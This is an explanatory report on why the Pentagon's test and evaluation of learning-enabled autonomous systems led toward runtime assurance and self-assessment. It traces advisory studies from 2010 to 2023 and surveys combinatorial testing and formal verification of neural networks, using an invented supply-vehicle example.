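# Why testing learning systems led the Pentagon to runtime self-assessment

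## How the Pentagon tests systems before fielding, and what learning changes

The US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; called the Department of War in some documents since late 2025) ordinarily decides whether a weapon or vehicle is fit for use through test and evaluation, in which testers run the system under planned conditions and judge from the data whether it does what the department requires. From about 2010 on, test officials and advisory boards argued that this would not be enough for systems that learn from data, because nobody could test such a system in all the conditions it would later meet. They concluded that part of the assurance had to come from monitoring the system in operation. This was part of what led the department to runtime self-assessment, in which a machine checks, while it is operating, whether it is staying within set limits or is likely to succeed at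 its task.

In this invented example, the Army wants an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry supplies along unpaved tracks. A camera feeds software trained on labeled photographs to recognize obstacles, and conventional software then steers or brakes. The example's requirement is that at speeds up to 25 km/h the vehicle must stop before any obstacle more than 30 cm high, by day or at dusk, in dry weather, rain or dust.

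### From requirement to fielding

Department of Defense policy calls for testers to check, while the requirements are still being written, that the key technical ones are measurable, testable and achievable. A requirement to "avoid obstacles" is too vague to test, so it needs to specify details such as a height, a speed and a list of weather conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that this early involvement has often been minimal for traditional systems, but treats it as much more important for autonomous ones, whose designers have to build in the means of testing.

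Developmental testing then checks whether the system meets its specification. Contractors and the government both do this testing before initial production or deployment, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Testers start with individual parts and work up to the whole system. For the supply vehicle, engineers would test the camera software on stored images, measure the brakes on a track, and finally drive the complete vehicle at barrels and logs in blown dust.

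Operational testing asks whether representative users can do the mission with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires initial operational tests to put trained operators into field trials under realistic combat conditions, with equipment representative of what the forces will receive. The contractor's own people may take part only as far as they would in real deployments. Testers judge operational effectiveness, which the instruction defines as the degree to which the *unit equipped with the system* can carry out its missions, and operational suitability, which takes in reliability, maintenance, safety and training. So a supply company would take several vehicles on an exercise, with mud, an opposing force and radio interference, and the question would be whether the supplies arrived. (Live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality,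 is a separate strand.)

In the Air Force, developmental and operational testing traditionally did not overlap. A system that failed developmental testing went back to its engineers, one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed both could be fielded. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by an expert committee for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says this process worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years. The committee concluded that the process was not designed for AI and does not work for it.

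Certification runs alongside the tests. A certifying authority attests to one property, such as safety, airworthiness or the ability to exchange data with other systems, and the program manager works out which certificates the system needs and when. An official called the milestone decision authority then decides whether the program moves to its next stage, using the test reports to help judge the risk. No test program eliminates risk, so approval in effect means accepting what remains. Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, face two additional reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The supply vehicle carries no weapon, so it would not need these reviews.

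The department is revising parts of this process. In a November 2025 memorandum, according to GAO, the Secretary ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements. GAO reported in 2026 that large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the operational test office's capacity to oversee programs. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the department planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of the year.

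### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that the requirements and the system fit the real task. The supply vehicle could pass verification by stopping before every obstacle over 30 cm tall, and still drive into a ditch. That would be a validation failure, because the requirement covers only things that stick up from the ground.

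A test produces measurements, whereas verification and validation are judgments that can also draw on simulation, mathematical proof and inspection of the data a component learned from. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accordingly classes verification and validation as evaluation activities that use test results. The claim that nobody can verify a system is therefore different from the claim that nobody can test it in every condition, and it needs more argument.

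The same guidebook applies verification and validation to learned software. Verification shows that the software has learned, meaning that it performs reasonably on data its developers kept out of training. Validation shows that this performance is adequate for the intended environment and manner of use. If the developers of a hypothetical chemical detector are rewarded above all for a high detection rate, training will heavily penalize missed attacks. The detector would then score very well on the developers' chosen measure, but it might raise so many false alarms that no unit could use it.

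### What a learned component is

A learned component gets its behavior from training data instead of hand-written rules. In the most common form of training, developers give the software many examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the software's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error in its outputs. Developers then measure performance on examples they held back. A computer vision component may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no single one has a plain meaning that a tester could check against a requirement. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook distinguishes learned components from older, rule-based AI, which from a tester's point of view is "just software" and can be tested with standard methods.

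In this report, a learning system is any system with one or more learned components, whether or not those components keep changing after delivery. Many do not change, because their developers train them, fix the parameters and install the result, which computes the same function until somebody replaces it. The supply vehicle's camera component is frozen in this way. It may still behave unexpectedly, because it will receive images that nobody tried, but last year's test results are about the same component that is on board now.

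It is harder to show that a component will perform as intended if it keeps learning in the field. Its parameters change with experience, so the component in service differs somewhat from the one tested, and the test results become less applicable over time. Testers then have to account for performance that varies over time and repeat earlier tests for both worst-case and average performance.

A common practice falls between the two. Developers collect data from operations, retrain the component at a base or a factory and send out a new version. Each version is frozen, so it can be tested before release. For systems with safety-critical or mission-critical roles, the National Academies committee backed a new operational test before any substantive update, possibly a short one in simulation.

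Official language often doesn't distinguish components that learn in the field from those that are frozen. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, describes AI systems as continuously evolving and fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past". That is true of a component that learns in the field. A frozen component changes only as often as its developers choose to update it, and the department could slow those updates if it wished. The harder argument about frozen components concerns the range of conditions they will meet.

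### The operating envelope and distribution shift

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system is expected to work. For an aircraft, it might be a range of altitudes and cruising speeds and a list of permissible weather. For the supply vehicle, it is the speeds, light and weather in the requirement.

Testers have never tried every point in an envelope. If eight factors describe a run of the supply vehicle (speed, light, dust, rain, slope, surface, type of obstacle, angle of approach) and each has five settings, there are 390,625 (5⁸) combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all would take more than seven years of driving around the clock. Testers instead pick a small, well-spread set of points and infer what happens in between. This works for brakes because braking distance on a given surface grows roughly with the square of the speed, so runs at 10 and 25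 km/h give a good idea of the distance at 18. When a physical system's behavior does change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near the speed of sound, engineers usually know in advance where the change will occur.

For many learned components, testers can't reliably infer performance between tested conditions from the results at those conditions. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, small changes in input can produce sudden, large changes in output, and unacceptable performance may occur at points throughout the range of conditions, not just at its edges. In most cases no theory predicts where those points are. A camera component that recognizes a log at noon and at dusk may still miss it at four o'clock with a shadow across it. Standard statistical test designs assume a smooth response between tested points, so they tend to make a learned component look more predictable than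 it is. Repeating a test exactly is also difficult, since two runs at the same barrel never produce quite the same image. The guidebook recommends automated searches for failures between the planned test points and, in some cases, mathematical methods that put a bound on the worst error. These methods reduce the uncertainty, but they require more resources and don't restore a simple rule for inferring performance between the points.

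A separate difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Suppose the photographs for the supply vehicle came from a wooded proving ground, with a few dusty days among them, and the Army then sends the vehicle to a desert. Dust is inside the operating envelope because the requirement lists it, but the training data include hardly any dust of that color and density over those rocks. Nothing guarantees that the data developers collect will match the conditions in the envelope. An opponent can also widen the difference on purpose, with camouflage or decoys.

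The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded AI models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The first claim is hard to dispute for any system used in war. The second is a matter of degree, because a well-trained component copes with many scenes it has never encountered. Safety depends on how often it fails, how badly, and whether anyone notices in time.

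### The operator who used to fill the gaps

Military vehicles have always met situations that no tester foresaw. A driver who finds a bridge washed out or a child standing in the road stops and works out what to do. Testers didn't have to include such situations in the truck's test plan, because it had a driver, and the services trained drivers separately. Operational testing judges the unit equipped with the system, so the result covers people and machine together and includes the people's ability to improvise without anyone having to specify it.

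The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook names the lack of an operator in continuous control as a key challenge of testing autonomous systems, because the system itself must observe, orient, decide and act through a wide range of conditions. Responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A soldier driving a vehicle can rely on good sense, but for an autonomous vehicle someone must write the behavior down as a requirement, build it and test it. The guidebook's list of common problems begins with requirements for autonomous behavior that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable.

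Autonomy and learning are separate properties that cause separate problems. An uncrewed vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules has no driver, but testers can still read the rules. A learned component that only highlights obstacles on a screen in a crewed truck may be erratic, but the driver can look out of the window and brake. The supply vehicle has both problems, because its learned component's failures are hard to predict and nobody is aboard to catch them. Even a driver may not catch every failure, however. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that people tend to over-trust automated systems, and says that a human who monitors a machine must stay effective when overworked, tired or bored.

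Suppose the vehicle has passed its tests, been certified and received the decision authority's approval, and then comes upon a coil of wire lying across the track, which was in neither its training photographs nor its trials. Equipment on board might still prevent an accident in one of two ways. With runtime assurance, a simple monitor could hand control to a trusted fallback before the vehicle broke a stated limit. With competence self-assessment, the vehicle could estimate its own chance of success under present conditions and slow down or ask for help. If testing before fielding cannot cover the operating envelope, can monitoring in operation protect against the conditions that testing missed?

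## What test officials and advisory studies said between 2010 and 2023

The Pentagon's interest in that question grew partly out of worry about manpower costs. In June 2009, Air Force leaders asked the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, which technologies it should invest in over the next decade. Dahm ranked manpower as the largest cost that new technology might reduce, and he thought machines that could work with little supervision could help reduce it. His findings appeared in the US Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), whose main theme was far greater use of autonomous systems. But Dahm saw the lack of any known way to certify these systems as an obstacle.

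### Systems with too many states to test

Dahm argued that a highly adaptive system can receive so many possible inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them. He inferred that existing methods could not verify these "near-infinite state systems", and that nobody could therefore certify them for any but comparatively trivial uses.

If the supply vehicle's camera delivered images of 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel in one of 256 shades of gray, the number of possible images would have more than 24,000 digits. But a program that only brightens those images has just as many possible inputs, and engineers can verify it by reading its code. The number of possible inputs therefore doesn't by itself determine whether engineers can verify a system, so Dahm's inference needs further support.

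Dahm thought developers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified for use without suitable methods of verification and validation. He thought an adversary that didn't require certification could field such systems sooner and gain an advantage. He expected research on these methods to take a decade or more and wanted the Air Force to lead it. In his summary, he described the necessary methods as "as-yet undeveloped" and didn't specify whether they would be applied before fielding or during operation.

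The report gave Dahm's opinion and was not official policy. But in the foreword to the 2011 book edition, *Technology Horizons*, the Secretary and chief of staff of the US Air Force wrote that they were concentrating a meaningful portion of the Air Force Research Laboratory's effort on the technologies Dahm had identified. One of the book's four "grand challenges" was to develop trusted, highly autonomous decision-making systems.

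### Wartime systems that skipped formal testing

Two years after Dahm's report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, produced *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force reported that the services had rushed most uncrewed systems to theater to meet wartime needs, with inadequate support, training and plans for using them. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) quoted the board's remark that autonomy already in the field had "by-passed the formal test process" because of the demands of recent conflicts.

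The task force's explanation for the slow spread of autonomy also differed from Dahm's. It found that the services were neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing, path planning, and automatic return to base after a loss of communications. A lack of methods for verifying near-infinite state systems can hardly explain that neglect. The task force blamed poor design, uncoordinated research by the services, and operators who doubted that the machines would behave as intended.

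In 2012, the board recommended that the department's acquisition chief create developmental and operational test techniques for the particular problems of autonomy, including training that would build operators' trust. It also advised against sorting systems into "levels of autonomy", because such scales focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. The main recommendations that the task force's co-chairs listed at the front of the report did not include monitoring systems in operation.

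### The 2015 strategy

In April 2011, the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priority areas for research, and officials later set up four working groups on its technical problems. The group on testing, verification and validation wrote the 2015 strategy. Only two of the group's ten charter members came from organizations concerned mainly with testing (the Army Evaluation Center and the Test Resource Management Center). The others came from research laboratories, research offices, intelligence organizations and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The strategy was a plan for research and imposed no test requirements on programs.

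The group defined autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment, whereas automation was limited to the actions its designers had planned. This ability accounts for much of the difficulty of testing autonomous systems, because a test plan can list only situations that somebody has anticipated.

The group drew four challenges from workshops held with the Air Force Research Laboratory in fiscal year 2013. It called the first "state-space explosion", because the number of combinations of conditions, factors and interactions grows exponentially and nobody can search or test them all. The second was unpredictable environments, which include other actors who react to what the system does. A system's earlier decisions may also affect its later ones, so testers have to consider sequences of situations as well as single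 ones. The third was emergent behavior, in which interactions produce effects that no designer intended. For instance, two supply vehicles that each obeyed a sensible rule about giving way might block a narrow track indefinitely. The fourth was communication between people and machines. The group wrote that existing certification removed the need for trust by simulating and testing every operational situation, and it asked what could support trust where such testing was impossible.

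The strategy then listed six gaps in the department's methods. Programs lacked verifiable requirements for autonomous behavior and common standards for modeling and design. Test ranges and testers were not ready for systems that learn or adapt. Certification often relied on a human operator to make up for software that copes badly with errors and new situations. The department had no adequate way to verify behavior during operations, and programs could seldom reuse one another's evidence.

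In discussing verification during operations, the group observed that the human operator had been "the ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism". It expected that relying on people alone would become neither feasible nor safe as autonomy increased. Something else would have to confine the system's learning or adaptive parts, and the group wanted this to make it possible to field the system "without full, exhaustive testing".

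The five goals were the group's research program for closing these gaps.

| Goal | Research sought | When the evidence would arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Tools that turn requirements into precise statements that engineers can check | Before design |
| 2. Evidence-based design | Proofs and records of safety at every level of the design, to reduce later testing | During design |
| 3. Cumulative evidence | Ways to record, combine and reuse results from simulations and tests | From early research to operational testing |
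| 4. Prediction and recovery at run time | Monitoring and fallbacks that keep behavior within limits | During operation |
| 5. Assurance arguments | Reusable assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe | Throughout, for the certifying board |

The group gave cost as one reason for the second goal. It warned that people were already accepting higher risk because of the rising cost of testing, and that the cost of testing adaptive and learning systems could jeopardize their adoption.

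### Goal 4 and the meaning of runtime assurance

The group proposed Goal 4 for the most demanding adaptive and non-deterministic systems. Engineers would build in a mechanism that provably confined such a system to allowable, predictable and recoverable behavior. Much of the analysis and testing would then shift from the complicated system to this simpler mechanism. In the supply vehicle, the obstacle-recognition software might remain an "untrusted component", in the strategy glossary's term, while a monitor switched to a simple braking program if the vehicle came too close to a limit.

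Even with Goal 4 met, much work would remain before fielding. According to the glossary, the monitor and the components that take over from the untrusted one must all be certified. The group also expected the design methods of Goal 2 to help specify the allowable behavior and validate the monitoring mechanism. A vehicle with a badly chosen braking limit would be unsafe even if the monitor enforced the limit perfectly.

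The group expected unease about fielding a system without exhaustive testing. It replied that this unease wrongly assumed existing software is tested exhaustively, when it instead passes a series of checks that increase confidence in it. The reply is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the strategy's introduction, in which the group described testing all possible states and inputs as the standard practice that autonomy would make unachievable. If testers never did this, autonomy cannot have ended it. This does not affect the more modest claim that autonomy makes it harder to infer performance in untested conditions from the tests that were run.

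A larger inconsistency concerns whether runtime assurance supplements offline tests (those done outside operation) or replaces them. Under Goal 4, the group wanted engineers to show that a system was safe and secure enough "not only through offline tests" but also by monitoring it in operation, predicting its behavior and recovering from problems as they arose. The glossary uses nearly the same wording, but defines runtime assurance as an argument that supports this conclusion "not through reliance on offline tests" but through the monitoring, prediction and recovery.

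If monitoring supplements testing, the supply vehicle's safety case must include results from the camera trials as well as evidence about the monitor. If monitoring replaces testing, the program could leave the camera trials out. The engineers would argue that the camera's failure rate doesn't affect safety because the vehicle stops in time whatever the camera misses.

Most of the strategy fits the first reading. The group called its goals "multiple, additive methods", wrote that testing must remain a significant part of verification and validation, and assumed that no single method would be adequate. It described existing methods as insufficient "by themselves", which suggests adding to them. But the strategy also discusses shifting the burden to a simpler mechanism and fielding systems without exhaustive testing, which gives the second reading some support.

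The glossary's definition comes from a 2013 Air Force Research Laboratory study of runtime assurance, whose lead author, Matthew Clark, was a charter member of the working group. The group may have softened the definition for a department-wide document, or it may not have noticed the difference. In another laboratory report, *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*, Clark, Kearns and colleagues asked how to "supplement" traditional test methods. At least four of that report's six authors are also listed as contributors to the strategy, so the milder reading is probably closer to what these researchers intended.

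Even the stronger definition covers only safety and security. A monitor that stopped the supply vehicle in front of every bush would prevent collisions, but the vehicle would never deliver its supplies. Under either definition, the department would still need to test whether the vehicle could do its job.

### Trustworthiness at design time and run time

The Defense Science Board's next study, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), gave self-assessment a larger role. Like the 2012 task force, its members wanted the department to adopt autonomy faster, and they thought trust was the central difficulty. Designers had to make a system trustworthy for its intended missions. Once it was deployed, people or other machines had to be able to tell whether it was working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", and someone or something had to be able to take appropriate action if it was not. The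 board thought a system's trustworthiness would inevitably vary during operation, so it wanted systems to provide ways to assess and deal with this variation at run time.

Runtime self-assessment goes further than enforcing a limit. The board noted that a machine may lack awareness of itself or its surroundings, and its examples included a low battery, ice on a wing and false satellite-navigation signals. Subtler cases included a system failing to recognize that it was operating outside its design assumptions. A supply vehicle, for example, might detect dust thicker than any in its training photographs and warn the company waiting for it, even though it was not about to hit anything.

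According to the study, designers could encode a system's operating limits directly, or the system could use modeling and simulation during operation to guide its behavior inside and outside those limits. The board acknowledged that the boundaries of competence depend on the situation, may change, and may violate the original design assumptions, which would make a fixed list of limits hard to get right.

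As an example of a monitor, the board described a robot that would run each incoming sequence of commands on an onboard simulator and carry out the commands only if the predicted outcome met established rules. This could catch an intruder's harmful commands as well as honest mistakes. The study also described a robotics competition held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. When the communication link could not give operators live updates, they watched a simulation of their robot to help them decide when to intervene. An automatic safety check needs a more accurate simulator than an operator's display does. If the simulator had the wrong friction for mud, the supply vehicle's monitor might approve a descent that the real vehicle could not complete.

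The board wrote that software which learns and adapts "cannot be exhaustively tested". It reasoned that such software changes its behavior as it gathers data and may discover better answers than its testers expected, so there is no single known correct answer. Dahm had instead cited near-infinite inputs. The board's reasoning applies directly to components that keep learning in the field, but not in the same way to frozen ones such as the supply vehicle's camera software.

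For autonomous systems in general, the board proposed running thousands of simulated cases, measuring performance statistically, and then using live trials to check that the simulation matched reality in extreme cases. It asked the developmental and operational test offices to establish new methods for software that learns. It also recommended that programs plan and budget for data, simulation, verification, testing and self-monitoring from the earliest stages of development. The board intended self-monitoring to help human teammates judge when to rely on a machine and to help manage changes that earlier tests could not cover.

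### The trouble with monitors

By 2018 the milder wording had entered broader department planning. The *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* of August 2018 repeated that safety arguments should rest on monitoring and recovery in addition to offline tests. It also dropped the strategy's word "provably", so the mechanism only had to be able to confine a system. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, quoted the roadmap and then set out several difficulties with the idea. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, and wrote the paper for a meeting of American and British officials. The institute also carried out a project on testing autonomous systems for the Pentagon's developmental test office.

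The first difficulty was the range of behavior a monitor would have to watch. A monitor can check whether a vehicle is about to leave a road, but it's much harder to check whether the vehicle has misinterpreted its surroundings or is making a bad decision for some other reason. Haugh and colleagues wrote that any behavior that design and training could not make dependable would need both a monitor and a robust intervention ready. An opponent might also trigger the fallback deliberately. For example, if a strip of painted canvas could make the supply vehicle brake, an opponent could stop it without firing. Haugh and colleagues added that engineers would have to verify and validate the fail-safe systems too.

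They raised a similar objection to systems that report the reasons for their own behavior. Such reports might help testers find faults and help operators decide how far to trust a machine, but someone must check that the reports are true. That requires measuring the internal states of the software that makes decisions, which they called "cognitive instrumentation". A system's estimate of its own chance of success would need the same check, since the estimate may be as wrong as the action it concerns.

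Monitoring was one of four lines of research in the paper. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a specified property, for example that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is turning. These proofs did not yet work for very large systems, could not cover every property the department might want, and might become invalid after a design change. Adversarial testing searches for the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail. One prototype, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, ran autonomous software in a virtual environment and looked for conditions that produced poor or unstable performance. Testers could then prioritize those conditions in physical trials. Cognitive instrumentation would help them find out why the failures happened.

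The paper also separated two problems that earlier studies had tended to treat as one. The first is that a system may continue to learn after fielding, so testers have to predict how it might change. The second is that the training data may be flawed. The paper cited image software that had apparently learned to tell American from Russian equipment by how brightly lit the pictures were. A component that no longer learns can also have this kind of flaw, and inspecting the training data may reveal it before anyone builds a monitor.

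### Earlier evidence or later monitoring

The studies disagreed about where the department should put most of its effort. Although the 2015 strategy is notable for Goal 4, it called for most testing and evaluation to happen before engineers assembled the complete system for its final trials. According to the strategy, checking requirements, architectures and early design models would make the later work easier. Developmental and operational testing would then be a final verification of evidence collected over several years.

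In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board instead favored delivering basic software early, observing how people used it, and retesting with each addition. The board thought that the department's strict separation of developmental from operational testing hindered this. It suggested trying the approach on logistics software that learns, because experts can readily judge a delivery plan and programmers can restore an earlier version if the new one performs badly. Restoring earlier software is less helpful for a vehicle, because it can't undo an accident.

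The disagreement arises partly because the writers had different kinds of learning systems in mind. A final verification makes sense for a frozen component, but one that changes in use needs continuing evaluation. Cost and mission also matter. Haugh and colleagues expected that successful programs would often give up some capability to guard against the worst outcomes and to make the system's behavior understandable to people. A commander who needed supplies that night might resent a slower, more cautious vehicle, but they judged that the serious consequences of military errors would often justify the trade.

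The National Academies committee was certain in 2023 that fielded models would meet unfamiliar conditions, but it still wanted critical systems to go through a new operational test before any substantive update. Such a test could catch a fault in the supply vehicle's new camera software before the software reached the field. It would not help if the vehicle later met a coil of wire that neither the old test nor the new one had included.

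## Whether learning systems really cannot be verified before fielding

Nobody thought to include a coil of wire in either test of the supply vehicle, and every test plan will omit some such object. The claim that nobody can verify a learning system before fielding goes further than that. The argument for it, as it emerges from the studies of 2010 to 2023, has five premises:

1. There are too many possible conditions to test.
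2. Results at tested points don't justify conclusions about untested points, because a learned component has no physical model behind it.
3. Nobody can list in advance everything that the environment, with an opponent in it, will present.
4. Testing a sample of conditions cannot establish a very low failure rate.
5. Learning in the field makes earlier test results out of date.

Each premise is at least partly true, but some are just as true of ordinary software, which the department has fielded for decades. Those premises can't by themselves explain why learning systems need a new kind of assurance.

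### Too many conditions to test

If twelve factors describe a run of the supply vehicle and each has ten levels, there are 10¹² combinations, and trying them all at one test a second would take about 31,700 years. A million processors, each simulating one test a second, could finish in under 12 days. But six more ten-level factors would bring the time back to about 31,700 years, and the results would be only as accurate as the simulator.

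Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. This is true even of a program that only brightens images, which engineers verify by reading its code. The number of possible inputs therefore rules out only exhaustive testing, which was never practical for most software, although the Department of Defense's 2015 strategy described it as standard practice.

Testers can also use combinatorial testing, a smaller task in which they choose runs so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. Heavy dust, for example, would occur with every slope and every speed. The twelve factors form 66 pairs, each with 100 combinations of levels, for a total of 6,600. Each run covers 66 of these combinations, one for each pair of factors. At least 100 runs are necessary because any two factors alone have 100 combinations, and a standard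 construction covers all 6,600 in 121 runs.

The construction relies on 11 being prime. Each run has its own pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 10. The first eleven factors take the levels *b*, *b* + *a*, *b* + 2*a* and so on, starting again from 0 after 10, and the twelfth takes the level *a*. Every pair of levels from any two factors then occurs in exactly one run. The factors being tested have only ten levels, so testers replace the eleventh level with any of the others.

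The reduction from 10¹² runs to 121 depends on the assumption that failures usually involve only one or two factors. The 121 runs cover at most 12 percent of the three-way combinations, and covering all of those would take at least 1,000 runs. The assumption is often reasonable for hand-written code, where one or two conditions in the program may be enough to trigger a fault. It is less safe for the vehicle's camera software, because "a log in medium dust" describes countless different images, and the software may handle one correctly and fail on another. Combinatorial testing is still a sensible way to spread a limited number of runs across the operating envelope, but testers must then decide what those runs imply about the conditions they didn't test.

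### From tested points to untested ones

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists "black box" components, whose workings testers can't interpret, as a cause of unknown performance in untested scenarios. Hand-written code can also behave unexpectedly on inputs that weren't tested. For example, a program that compares a vehicle's speed with a limit of 25 km/h might go wrong at exactly 25. But an engineer who reads the comparison in the code will test 24, 25 and 26. The code handles whole groups of inputs in the same way, so one test can represent each group.

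A neural network, the usual learned component in a camera system, also divides up its inputs. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is thus either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for an engineer to go through like the branches of a program.

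Testing does support conclusions about average performance. If the camera software mislabels 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen images, its error rate on images of that kind is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Testers can't tell from this result which untried images it will get wrong, and the estimate holds only if future images come from the same mix. For this reason, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warned that accuracy on a test set can make people overconfident, especially when a system will operate where an opponent is active.

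They also described software that learns to move to a goal square on a grid. Its programmer may believe it has learned to find the goal, when it has actually learned to go to green squares. If the goal is also green in every test, the software will pass them all. More tests of the same kind would only strengthen the programmer's mistaken belief.

Testing alone therefore can't justify a conclusion about a particular untested input to a learned component. Mathematical proof sometimes can.

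### What engineers can prove about neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a property that specifies a set of inputs and a condition the outputs must meet for those inputs. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output or to find one that doesn't. A proof covers all the inputs in the set, however many there are and whether or not anyone has tested them.

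Many verifiers carry bounds through the network. Given the range of each input, the verifier calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. If even the worst value in the final range is acceptable, the property holds. But the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, copies it to two neurons, and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately gets a range from −1 to 1. If it splits the problem at *x* = 0.5, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, and further splits narrow the range more. Better methods track how the neurons depend on each other and so need fewer splits, but on a large network the number of splits may still grow until the verifier runs out of time.

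Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 main-track problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The organizers listed none of its answers as wrong. The same verifier won again the next year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of 3,373 main-track problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organizers listed one answer as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

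These totals show that the tools work, but not that engineers can prove 94 percent of what they would want to know about a fielded network. Entrants voted on which sets of problems counted in the main track, and the people who proposed the problems chose the network sizes and time limits. Some proposers also removed easy cases, so the figure may be too low in some respects and too high in others.

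The strongest results concern networks with few inputs. One set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. With only five inputs, engineers can state a property for a whole region of encounters, such as a limit on the advice when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Verifying the ten original properties once took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each problem. Another set concerns control systems with two to six variables, whose safety properties must hold throughout a bounded space of states. Engineers can verify the learned behavior of components like these before fielding, provided that the properties capture what matters.

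Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. One common property, local robustness, requires the network's label for a test image to stay the same if every color value changes slightly. Ladner and colleagues described six networks trained to resist such changes, with 10,000 test images for each. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

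One of these networks sorted images of only 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. It labeled 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 percent, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2 steps, on a color scale from 0 to 255, would alter the correct label. The developer trained another network of the same design to resist changes of up to 8 steps. Its ordinary accuracy was 57.2 percent, and the proven share was 35.5 percent. A supply vehicle needs both ordinary accuracy and protection against larger changes, but here that protection came with a large loss of accuracy.

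The competition does include larger networks. One has 138 million parameters and more than 150,000 inputs, although some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. In one set of problems, an object detector's main network was replaced with a much smaller one to make the detector easier to verify. In another set, about indoor robots, the examples of camera movement are 0.01 millimeters and 0.00025 degrees. A proof about such tiny changes is a real result, but a vehicle on a rough track moves its camera much further between images.

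### Requirements that nobody can write down

Cameras pose a more basic problem, which faster verifiers would not solve. The supply vehicle must stop before any obstacle more than 30 cm high. To verify the camera software against that requirement, an engineer would need a mathematical condition satisfied by exactly the pixel arrays that show such an obstacle. Nobody knows how to write one. If somebody did, the vehicle could use it to find obstacles without a learned component. A substitute is to verify local robustness, which means that if the network recognizes a picture of a log, it will also recognize nearly identical pictures, but this doesn't guarantee that it will recognize a different log.

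Researchers have found a partial way around this. In one set of competition problems, a generative network produces camera images of a vehicle ahead from five inputs: the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. Engineers can then write the property in terms of distance instead of pixels, and five inputs are far easier to handle than thousands. But the proof covers only images that the generative network can make. If it can't produce desert dust or coiled wire, the proof doesn't cover them. Someone also has to validate that its images represent the real world well enough, which a verifier cannot do.

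The proofs may also be unreliable. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so a counterexample might be valid on one machine and not on another. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not cover the computer on board, at least in borderline cases. Verifiers also have bugs, so for now an engineer who relies on a proof is also relying on the program that produced it. In 2026, the organizers listed 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one early-stage tool, 94 from another and 58 from a third. They hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that other software can check.

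### Conditions that nobody can list

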